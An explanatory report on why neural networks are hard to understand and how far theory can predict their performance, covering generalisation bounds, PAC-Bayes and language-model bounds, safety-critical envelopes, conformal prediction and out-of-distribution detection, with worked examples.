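# Why machine-learning models are poorly understood: theory, parameters and predicting performance on specific inputs

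## What a learned model is, and what an engineer wants to know about it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer fixes the general form of a calculation but leaves many of its numbers unset. A training procedure then chooses these numbers, called parameters, so that the program's outputs come close to the examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, most parameters are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Neural networks do work that nobody knows how to program by hand, yet the people who build them can seldom say in advance where a given model will perform well and where it will fail. Engineers expect to be able to say this of a bridge or an aircraft. It is harder for neural networks because little existing theory connects a network's design to its performance under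 particular conditions, and because the parameters do not individually stand for anything an engineer could check.

### How training sets the parameters

Four ingredients define a deep-learning system in the account that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give. The architecture is the form of the calculation, with the parameters (written together as θ) left open. The dataset is a collection of inputs, each paired with the wanted output. A loss function L(θ) scores how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted ones. Finally there is an update rule, which in its simplest form is

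new θ = old θ − η ∇L(old θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small positive number, so each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training starts from random parameter values and repeats this step many times.

Suppose a model with a single parameter, w, predicts y = wx. The only training example is x = 2 with a wanted output of 6, the loss is the squared error, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 adds 0.8 to w, and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. In a network with a million parameters, the slope for each one depends on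 the current values of the others, so each parameter's final value depends on where all of them started and how they changed together.

A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a model will do well on new cases, since a flexible enough model can fit those examples without learning anything that carries over. Engineers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure the error on those. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an imagined researcher predicts the mathematics grades of students in Portuguese schools on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model that uses only the student's grade in Portuguese has a mean squared error of 16.0 on the test set. A three-layer neural network reduces this to 8.9, so the typical miss falls from about four grade points to about three. The network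 also uses the students' other recorded attributes, which may account for some of the improvement. Performing well on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation. The test set measures it only for students like those in the dataset, not for students in another country.

### What one number stands for

An engineer can remove a resistor marked 220 ohms from a circuit and measure it. If the meter reads 300, the resistor is faulty, whatever the rest of the circuit looks like. A doctor can also question a number that isn't a physical property, such as the threshold in the written hospital rule "if temperature exceeds 38.5, alert". The doctor can look up what happened to patients at 38.2 degrees and change the threshold if the records justify it.

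An image classifier is a network that assigns a label such as "school bus" to a photograph. Suppose one of its weights is 0.0173. The network multiplies this weight by one activation (a number it computes internally while processing an input) and adds the product to many others. Nobody can check the value 0.0173 against a measurement or against expert knowledge of school buses.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a model "elementwise representational" if every variable, relation and parameter in it represents something in the phenomenon. Laura's straight line meets this definition. It predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 of a point more for each point above that average. If the assumptions behind the line hold, she can put a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91 around the 0.77 and compare it with other researchers' findings.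 The 0.77 has this meaning even though it was fitted to data, as the network's weights were. The weights are hard to interpret because of the network's form. A high value for a first-layer weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on everything else in the network, and many different sets of weights can produce identical outputs.

A model of this sort is nonsymbolic. Its knowledge is spread across many numbers, whereas a symbolic model has rules or terms that each stand for something. The distinction is not absolute. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that the first-layer weights of a vision network are easy to understand as small pictures, because they connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image. A weight in a deeper layer connects one internal quantity to another, and a reader has to work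 out what both quantities represent before interpreting the weight.

Companies keep the weights of many commercial models from outsiders, but their own staff, who have every number, have the same difficulty understanding them. An experimenter with access can record every weight, activation and gradient at each step of training, and the equations are known exactly because people wrote them. Simon and colleagues conclude that the central challenge is complexity rather than opacity, because the parts interact in nonlinear ways, in very many dimensions, on data that nobody has managed to characterise simply. Voss and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a large compiled program, where all the instructions are available but the investigator has to supply the variable names. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later research note, still calls reading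 a network like a program an "ambitious hope" of mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to work out a network's computation from its internals.

### Envelopes and dependability

Engineers use many things they don't fully understand. Instead of a full understanding of a learned model, they may want to know its performance envelope, which is the set of conditions under which a system performs to a stated standard. For example, the United States rule *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964) requires an aeroplane's structure to meet its strength requirements at each combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the boundaries of a diagram. (Load factor is roughly the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, and it rises in a tight turn.) The requirement doesn't cover conditions outside the boundary, so pilots stay within it.

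The rule applies to each combination, and there are infinitely many. Engineers can meet it because a few measurable quantities describe the relevant conditions and because structural mechanics relates the combinations to each other, so engineers can calculate results for those they haven't tested in flight.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to learned components. Its example is a component used during take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Too few take-offs happen below sea level to supply training data, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the component may encounter speeds in service that its specification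 doesn't cover.

The diagram shows both of those problems, but not a third. Some points lie inside the envelope the engineers drew but would lie outside it if they had included one more quantity. In the illustration, the model receives such a point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet and returns the response that suits Mach 0.225. Engineers cannot detect the mistake from the recorded speed and altitude alone. They may hope to find the missing quantity when the axes are speed and altitude, but a colour photograph of only 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and it is far from clear what the axes should be.

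An envelope describes performance, but an engineer also needs grounds for believing the description. The term for this is dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the two usual definitions. The older one is the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and the alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. A system that has never failed might satisfy the second definition by luck. The first is the relevant one here because it requires a justification, so dependability in this report means justified confidence that a system will do what is required when it is used.

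### Three questions about performance

People who ask whether a model is any good may want to know how well it does on average, where it works, or whether it will be right on the input now in front of it. A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. An engineer might test a classifier on 1,000 road photographs, 50 of them taken in fog, and find that it gets 20 of the foggy ones wrong and 10 of the other 950. Its average accuracy is 97 per cent. Sorting the photographs by weather begins to show where it works, since its accuracy is almost 99 per cent in clear conditions and 60 per cent in fog. Neither of those figures identifies the ten clear photographs it got wrong, and a driver relying on the classifier would want to know about such errors.

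Someone who could tell for every input whether the model would be right could work out the envelope of inputs it handles reliably, and its average performance on any mix of inputs. But you can't work out the envelope from the average, and knowing that an input is inside the envelope doesn't tell you whether the model will be right on it unless performance there is practically perfect.

Average accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. On a coast where half the photographs are foggy, the same classifier's accuracy drops to just under 80 per cent, although its parameters haven't changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on.

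The answer an engineer needs depends on how the model will be used. Average accuracy is enough for a film recommender. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while the builders of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case, such as a collision with a pedestrian. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers aim for a model that generalises to all environments. When that is the aim, nobody has the job of specifying the conditions in which the model is safe to use.

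### The problem as safety engineers put it

The National Academies, which advise the United States on science and engineering, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* in 2025. The report says that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, because the statistical assumptions behind them give little weight to rare events and because the components "cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions". Pappas chaired the committee, and Dietterich was a member. The committee looked at physical systems such as automated vehicles and medical robots, not chatbots, and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Models have become much more capable since then, but the theory has not advanced as much. Simon and colleagues, though optimistic, wrote in 2026 that it still plays little role in day-to-day practice.

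Much of the difficulty comes from how learned components are specified. An ordinary component has a written description of what it must do, and testers can check it against that description. The National Academies committee observes that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, and that no set of examples covers every input. For the inputs not covered, engineers have to assume a kind of smoothness, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs.

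The committee names five properties of machine learning that cause problems for safety engineers. The first is that the method is statistical. Training rarely reaches zero loss, and even a network that reaches it on the training data may err on new images, so its outputs are always approximate. This is a concern in a field where requirements can run to less than one failure in a billion. Some theorems bound the loss on new data, but according to the National Academies they rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

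It can also be unclear which inputs the training data cover. Nobody should trust a learned model on inputs outside that coverage, but coverage is hard to define for images because, measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other. Many projects also use data collected for another purpose, and the National Academies committee distinguishes several ways distribution shift can then arise. The training data may have missed part of the intended domain, such as stop signs in harsh weather, or may have come from a simulator. The mix of cases may also change, as when a hospital serving veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Coverage can fail in less obvious ways too. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, which an engineer might well have left out of a list of conditions that matter for recognising a bear.

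The third difficulty is that a model may not detect when an input falls outside its envelope. If it reliably did, a vague envelope would be tolerable. A network learns to represent only those aspects of its inputs that the training task requires, so if a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some respect that never varied during training, the network may represent it as a familiar object and give no warning. Adding a separate detector for fog or darkness does not remove the problem if that detector is also learned and makes errors of its own.

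The fourth property, described above, is that the model's internals are hard to understand. The committee adds the practical consequence that an engineer cannot look inside the model to find gaps in coverage, and so has to rely on testing to verify it. With a list of rules, an engineer might read through them and notice that none deals with snow.

The last is vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The National Academies report reproduces a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, labelled correctly. After a change invisible to the human eye, AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a change large enough to move the image across the boundary the network has learned between buses and ostriches. A designer who doesn't expect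 attacks may care less about adversarial inputs, but they still undermine the smoothness assumption, because they show that a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another that looks the same.

The committee reasonably replies that the component may not need to be dependable if the system around it is. Radar can catch what a camera misses, and a car can slow down when its vision system reports high uncertainty. These safeguards help to the extent that they fail on different occasions from the model and that the reported uncertainty is accurate for the input at hand. The second condition again raises the question of how the model performs on a single input, and the National Academies list it as research still to be done, separately from detecting inputs outside a model's domain of competence.

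A better theory of learning might help, though perhaps not where a safety engineer needs it most. Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging that mainly describes coarse aggregate statistics and emphasizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They hope it will one day provide foundations for safety work, but its most direct use would be predicting how well a model does on average.

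## Theorems that bound a model's average error

Learning theorists have proved more about a model's average performance than about where it works or whether it will be right on a particular input. Their main results are generalisation bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same source as the examples already seen. The simplest bound concerns an ordinary held-out test, and it is worth deriving in full because most of the others extend it.

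### The guarantee from a held-out test

Let R be the share of all inputs from some source that a classifier would get wrong. To estimate R, which is unknown, an engineer draws n examples independently from the source, none of them used in training, and measures the share R̂ that the classifier gets wrong. R̂ may be lower than R by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the probability that R̂ is lower than R by any given amount.

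Let X equal 1 when the classifier gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The quantity R − X then averages zero and varies over a range of length 1. Hoeffding showed that for such a quantity, and any positive number s, the average of e^(s(R − X)) is at most e^(s²/8). The examples are independent, so the product of these terms over all n examples averages at most e^(ns²/8). If R̂ falls short of R by t or more, that product is at least e^(snt). A positive quantity can reach a given level with a probability no greater than its average divided by that level, so the probability of such a lucky test is at most e^(ns²/8 − snt). This is smallest at s = 4t, which gives

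probability that R − R̂ is at least t ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable probability of failure, δ, and solving for t gives the margin to add to the test error:

margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. With 10,000 test examples, dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points. A classifier that gets 3 per cent of the test wrong therefore has a true error of at most 4.2 per cent, unless the test set is among the 5 per cent for which the bound fails. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the guarantee is the same for a straight line and a network with a trillion weights.

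### Using the training data instead

A held-out test already provides a guarantee with little effort, so theorists want another mainly as an explanation. The computer scientist Gintare Karolina Dziugaite told Communications of the ACM that held-out error is precise but "essentially silent" about why a model generalises. A bound computed from the training data would connect good performance on new inputs to some property of the model or of its training.

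The margin above doesn't apply to training error, because training picked the model for its low error on those very examples. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten true-or-false questions, it is more likely than not that at least one of them gets all ten right, and that person's score is no guide to their next ten answers. The remedy is to allow for everyone who might have been picked. Let |H| be the number of different models that training could have produced. Each has a probability of at most e^(−2nt²) of looking better than it is by t or more, so the probability that any of them does is at most |H| times as large. Solving for t as before gives

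margin = √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This margin covers every model in the collection at once, including the one that training selects. Because the number of models enters only through a logarithm, a modest search widens the margin only slightly. If an engineer picks the best of 1,000 finished models on a 10,000-example test set, the margin rises from 1.2 points to 2.2.

Training a neural network involves a much larger search. One million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 different settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.18 million. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is √(22,180,000 / 100,000), or about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 15 gives the engineer no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

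The same formula gives the largest collection of models allowed for a given margin and number of examples. For a margin of 0.1 with 50,000 examples, ln|H| can be at most about 997, so each model must be specified in about 1,440 bits, enough for 45 parameters of 32 bits each. Keeping all million parameters at the same margin would require about 1.1 billion examples.

The number of possible parameter settings depends on how precisely the computer stores each number. Classical theory avoids this dependence by using the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of models has a VC dimension equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way, using two labels. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC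 dimension is three. A bound based on the VC dimension is useful only when there are many more training examples than the VC dimension.

Neural networks easily fail that condition. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out that a network's VC dimension is usually at least its number of parameters. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous, because they have 56,448 weights and the training set has 55,000 images. Yet networks many times larger classify new digits well. The classical bounds allow for the worst model in the class, which is very bad for neural networks because they are flexible enough to fit even randomly assigned labels.

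### Charging less for simple models

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among all possible models, but the proof also works with unequal shares. A theorist can choose a weight P(h) for each model h before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow model h a failure probability of δP(h). The margin for that model then contains ln(1/P(h)) instead of ln|H|, so a model with a large weight gets a small margin even if the collection of models is enormous.

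Compression bounds give larger weights to models with shorter descriptions. If a C-bit file is enough to reconstruct a model h, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. A million-parameter network that compresses to 1,440 bits gets a margin slightly above 0.1. The bound applies to the reconstructed model, so compression that damages the model raises the bound's other term, the training error.

PAC-Bayes bounds (the initials stand for "probably approximately correct") apply the idea to a whole region of parameter settings. The theorist fixes a probability distribution P over parameters in advance. Training leads to another distribution Q, and the certified object is a stochastic network that draws fresh parameters from Q each time it makes a prediction. In a simplified form,

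average error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1) )

The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over parameters drawn from Q. It is large when Q concentrates on parameter values to which P assigns low probability. If adding noise to a network's weights barely increases its error, Q can be broad, which keeps the divergence small.

Dziugaite and Roy used this to obtain what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. They trained networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the centre and width of a distribution around each trained network to minimise the bound. The resulting bounds on error were between 16 and 22 per cent. For the network with the lowest bound, the divergence was equivalent to about 7,400 bits, whereas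 its 471,000 parameters would take 15 million bits to write out. When they trained a network on random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

Upper bounds computed from held-out images were about 3 per cent for the same task, so the PAC-Bayes bound is at least five times looser. It also applies to the noisy network, not the one ordinary training produced. Later work has narrowed the gap between the two kinds of bound. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 PAC-Bayes bound of about 2.3 per cent on MNIST for a stochastic network with a measured error of about 1.4 per cent.

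### A limit on the method

Many bounds for networks rely on uniform convergence, which means showing that training error and true error are close for every model in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found two problems with this approach.

The first came from an experiment with five-layer networks trained on different amounts of MNIST data, with the weights updated after every image. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to a little over a third of its value, but two published bounds that depend on the sizes of the weights grew nearly fivefold, because the weights moved further from their starting values. Bounds that grow as the test error falls are a poor explanation of why it falls, although these bounds behaved better when each update used more images.

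They also proved that in some cases no refinement would help. In their simplest example, each input has a short signal part that reveals its class and a very long part that is pure noise. One training step gives a linear classifier the right weights for the signal, but it also stores the sum of the training examples' noise in the remaining weights. On a training example, the signal contributes 4 to the score for the correct class, and the example's own noise contributes about 32. On a new example, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise is almost uncorrelated with the stored sum and contributes little, so the classifier is nearly always right.

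Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. But the altered dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for all the models at once on nearly all probable datasets, so it can't exclude every model's bad dataset. The best possible bound of this kind is therefore close to 1 for a classifier whose true error is close to 0, even if the class contains only models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units.

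Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and true error in both directions, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in these examples too. The theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights. It doesn't affect held-out tests, where the model is fixed before anyone draws the sample, and it doesn't rule out good bounds for a compressed or noisy version of a network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compressing a network or adding noise to it may allow good bounds by removing the noise it has stored. If so, a bound for the altered network explains only part of why the original generalises.

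### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for this task. They treated each document as one example because tokens in the same document depend on one another. They trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model design with 124 million parameters, restricting learning to a small set of adjustable numbers. Their upper bound on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong was 96.41 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. For GPT-2 trained normally, the bound was vacuous. The result proves that the restricted model learned something that carries over to new documents, although it often wrote ungrammatical text.

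Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got much lower ceilings by treating each token as a data point. They used a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens and Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's argument to sequences whose items depend on earlier ones. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, with weights rounded to about two bits each, the ceiling was 47.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.26 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model has the higher ceiling because it takes more bits to describe. By the formula above, two bits per parameter adds roughly 6 percentage points to the smaller model's ceiling and 20 to the larger model's.

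These models write good text, but the guarantee is only an average over the contexts already in the dataset, with a new next token drawn for each. The theorem doesn't cover a context outside the dataset, such as a question a user has just typed. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many contexts have several plausible continuations, so a model can't do well on fresh tokens by memorising the old ones. They also estimated the quantity that the theorem bounds for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it correlated closely with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is useful evidence about generalisation, but it was observed in a few related models and isn't part of the proof.

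In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the ceiling changes as models grow. They used the Pythia family of open models at points where training had used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They measured error by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss on a single token has no upper limit, which would break the proof, so they mixed a small amount of random guessing into the model's predictions. As a rough illustration with typical values, a training loss of about 2 plus a margin of about 1.8 gives a guaranteed ceiling of about 3.8, while random guessing over 50,000 tokens scores about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to about 45.

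In Finzi and colleagues' analysis, the margin shrinks as models get larger because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage. But the largest term in the bound doesn't fall if the number of bits per parameter is fixed. They argue from training curves that the information in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count, which would eventually reduce that term too. The bound still concerns next-token prediction on training contexts, and they acknowledge that the quality of the text a model writes may be more relevant.

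### Results from 2026

Some recent work bounds the loss using something other than the number of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the number of active features, which are properties of the text that the model represents internally. For GPT-2 Small, the upper bound was 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 for random guessing. The bound became vacuous when the calibration sample was reduced from 200,000 to 32,000.

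Bounds now also exist for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They treated the original model as fixed in advance, so only the changes to it counted towards the description length. After they heavily compressed those changes, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11 per cent of the compressed model's measured accuracy. The compressed models kept 84–97 per cent of the performance of models trained in the usual way. The guarantee requires that the original model did not depend on the sampled problems, which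 is hard to check, and many of these problems came from public collections.

Göring and colleagues bound a network's error without counting anything about its parameters. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into five parts and trained a network without each part. They then gave each omitted image the most common label among the training images with the most similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. For a design called ResNet-50, this rule was wrong on 5.7 per cent of the omitted images and disagreed with the network on 1.8 per cent. On separate unlabelled images, that network disagreed with one trained on all the data 1.2 per cent of the time. The full network can be wrong only if the rule is wrong or one of these two disagreements occurs, so the three rates, plus allowances for chance, give a ceiling on its error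 of 12.4 per cent. Its measured test error was 4.3 per cent.

This bound applies to the network itself, without added noise or compression, and is tight by the standards of the field. But it uses held-out examples at every stage, so it is closer to a test than to the classical bounds. Göring and colleagues warn against over-trust and state that the bound doesn't certify robustness or overall safety in deployment.

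### No free lunch

Compression bounds on error are low only when a model with a short description fits the data. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that such a model can't be guaranteed to exist for every problem. David Wolpert proved a general version of the theorem in the 1990s. In a simple version, each input in a finite set has a yes-or-no label, and every possible labelling is equally likely. Every learning algorithm then has an expected error of exactly one half on the inputs it hasn't seen.

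To see the proof, suppose there are eight inputs, each with one of two labels, and the training data contain five of them. The other three can be labelled in eight ways, all equally likely whatever the five known labels are. Any set of three predictions therefore matches 1.5 of the labels on average, so a sophisticated network does no better than random guessing.

It follows that an algorithm can't guarantee good performance on unseen inputs without some assumption about the source of the data. Some algorithms can still be better than others in practice, because the labels of real photographs are nothing like a random draw from all possible labellings. The theorem is also consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. If the labels really were random, the error on a held-out test would be near 50 per cent, and the bound would still be correct.

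The compression bound also holds for every labelling, but it is useful for few of them. There are 2^50,000 ways to give two labels to 50,000 examples, and models of up to 1,440 bits can reproduce fewer than 2^1,441 of them. A good fit from so short a description is therefore strong evidence of a pattern in the data. Lotfi and colleagues observed the bound's dependence on pattern in 2023, when shuffling the tokens in each training sequence made the ceiling on first-choice errors vacuous.

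### Why a tight bound is not an envelope

Even a low bound applies only to a model's average error. The classifier of road photographs in the previous section made 30 errors on 1,000 test images, so by Hoeffding's inequality its true error is at most 6.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound doesn't show that the classifier performs poorly in fog. An engineer could compute a separate bound for fog, but with only 50 foggy images it would be 17 percentage points above the measured error. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, darkness and rain, make 1,024 combinations. Testing each on 10,000 images would take about 10 million labelled photographs, and each bound would still apply only to the average error within its combination.

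The theorems also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. The same classifier's error on the foggy coast is about three times the ceiling, which doesn't contradict the theorems because those inputs come from a different source. The computer scientist Boaz Barak told Communications of the ACM that real-world datasets aren't samples from a well-defined distribution in the way the mathematics requires. The National Academies also object to the assumption of a single unchanging distribution. They call for theory built around scenarios, in which a component would have to keep risk below a set level across a range of possible mixes of conditions.

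When a representative labelled sample is available, testing the model on it usually gives a tighter bound on its error. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to CIFAR-10's 10,000 labelled test images would bound ResNet-50's error at 5.5 per cent, less than half the 12.4 per cent from the more elaborate method. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for description length disappears when a separate labelled sample is available. They estimated training accuracy from 4,096 problems, and the same number of held-out problems would give a margin of 1.9 percentage points without compressing the model.

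## Guarantees for a single input: theorems and computer proofs

Even with a guaranteed limit on its average error, a classifier can be wrong about the photograph it has just received. Two other kinds of guarantee apply more closely to a single input. Statisticians can replace a model's answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. Computer scientists can prove that a particular trained network meets a requirement for every input in a region. But the statistical guarantee is still an average over inputs, and a proof is possible only if the requirement can be stated mathematically.

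### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets around any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain it with an image classifier that gives each possible label a probability. Those probabilities may be badly wrong, so the method checks them against some labelled images that played no part in training. With 500 such images and a target of 90 per cent, the steps are:

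1. Give each of the 500 images a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 451st, which is 501 × 0.9 rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new image, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.85. If the classifier gives a new photograph a probability of 0.6 for fox squirrel, 0.2 for grey squirrel and less than 0.15 for each other label, the set contains both squirrel labels. A clearer photograph with 0.95 for fox squirrel gets a set containing only fox squirrel.

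The new image also has a score, but computing it requires knowing the correct label. If the image comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label exactly when the score is among the lowest 451, which has probability 451/501, or just over 90 per cent.

The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that it holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the sample is small. A bad model produces large sets, which are of little use. But the argument requires the new input to be interchangeable with the earlier ones, and distribution shift breaks this condition.

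The same method works when the model predicts a number. The score is then the size of the model's error, and the prediction set is the range within q of the prediction.

### A group that the average conceals

The 90 per cent is an average over all the inputs that might arrive. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show why this matters with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. Suppose nine patients in ten are over 25, and that the model's prediction for these patients is within 5 units of the truth 98 per cent of the time. For younger patients it is that close only 18 per cent of the time. Overall coverage is

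0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 88.2 + 1.8 = 90 per cent

so a range of 5 units either way satisfies the guarantee, and the doctor is wrong about most young patients. The method has no way to avoid this, because it pools everyone's errors and chooses a single width. Angelopoulos and Bates report the same tendency in the image recipe above, which covers hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an improved score that adds up the classifier's probabilities from the likeliest label down to the correct one. The improvement is only as good as the probabilities, however, and those were the reason for calibrating in the first place.

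A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which means a 90 per cent chance of being right for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Any method that did would have to return ranges of infinite average length at almost every input, except for inputs that recur with positive probability.

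The reason is that a finite sample contains nobody exactly like the new patient. Suppose a method gives this patient a range of 10 to 15, and a second population is identical to the first except that people extremely similar to this patient respond with a change of 1,000. If that group is small enough, a sample from the second population will almost certainly include none of them. The method then receives the same kind of data and returns the same range, which excludes 1,000. To keep its guarantee in both populations, the method must usually include 1,000 in the range, and the same reasoning applies to every other number.

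Assuming that similar patients respond similarly would rule out the second population. With such assumptions, statisticians can approach conditional coverage as the sample grows, but the guarantee then depends on the assumptions being true.

Barber and colleagues looked for an intermediate guarantee of 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. A crude way to get this is to demand 99.5 per cent coverage overall. The method then misses at most 0.5 per cent of patients, and even if they all belong to one group containing a tenth of the population, coverage in that group is still 95 per cent. They proved that essentially no method can do better than this crude one. If errors follow a bell curve, the crude method makes the ranges about 43 per cent wider, which a doctor might accept. For groups as small as one patient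 in a thousand, the ranges are about twice as wide as the original ones, and the calibration sample must contain at least 19,999 patients.

Stronger guarantees are possible if an engineer lists the groups in advance and calibrates separately on each one. For example, 50 foggy photographs are enough for prediction sets with 90 per cent coverage in fog, using the 46th lowest score as the cutoff. This coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over foggy photographs, so an unlucky sample of 50 can give less. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each input the widest range that any of its groups requires.

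The list of groups can't be too rich, though. One natural choice is every ball of inputs, meaning all inputs within some distance of a central one. Barber and colleagues proved, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, that this choice gains nothing over the crude method when the number of dimensions is more than twice the number of examples. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so an engineer would need more than 75,000 examples to have any chance of gaining from it. Statisticians are still looking for compromises. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions one by Zhang and Candès that gets approximate coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

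### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

All of these guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the calibration data. A system that recognised inputs that don't could decline to answer them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this kind of recognition can be learned in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending results they first published in 2022. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar inputs and must later sort a mixture of familiar and novel ones. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for any familiar and novel sources in a stated collection.

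The task isn't learnable if the sources are unrestricted. If some inputs could come from either source, the best decision about them depends on how common they are among the novel inputs, which can't be learned from the training data. The task can be impossible even when the two sources never overlap, because a finite sample may not be enough to tell whether the inputs between two training examples are novel or ones the familiar source would eventually have produced. Fang and colleagues proved that fully connected neural networks can learn the task for non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but far too large for that to help.

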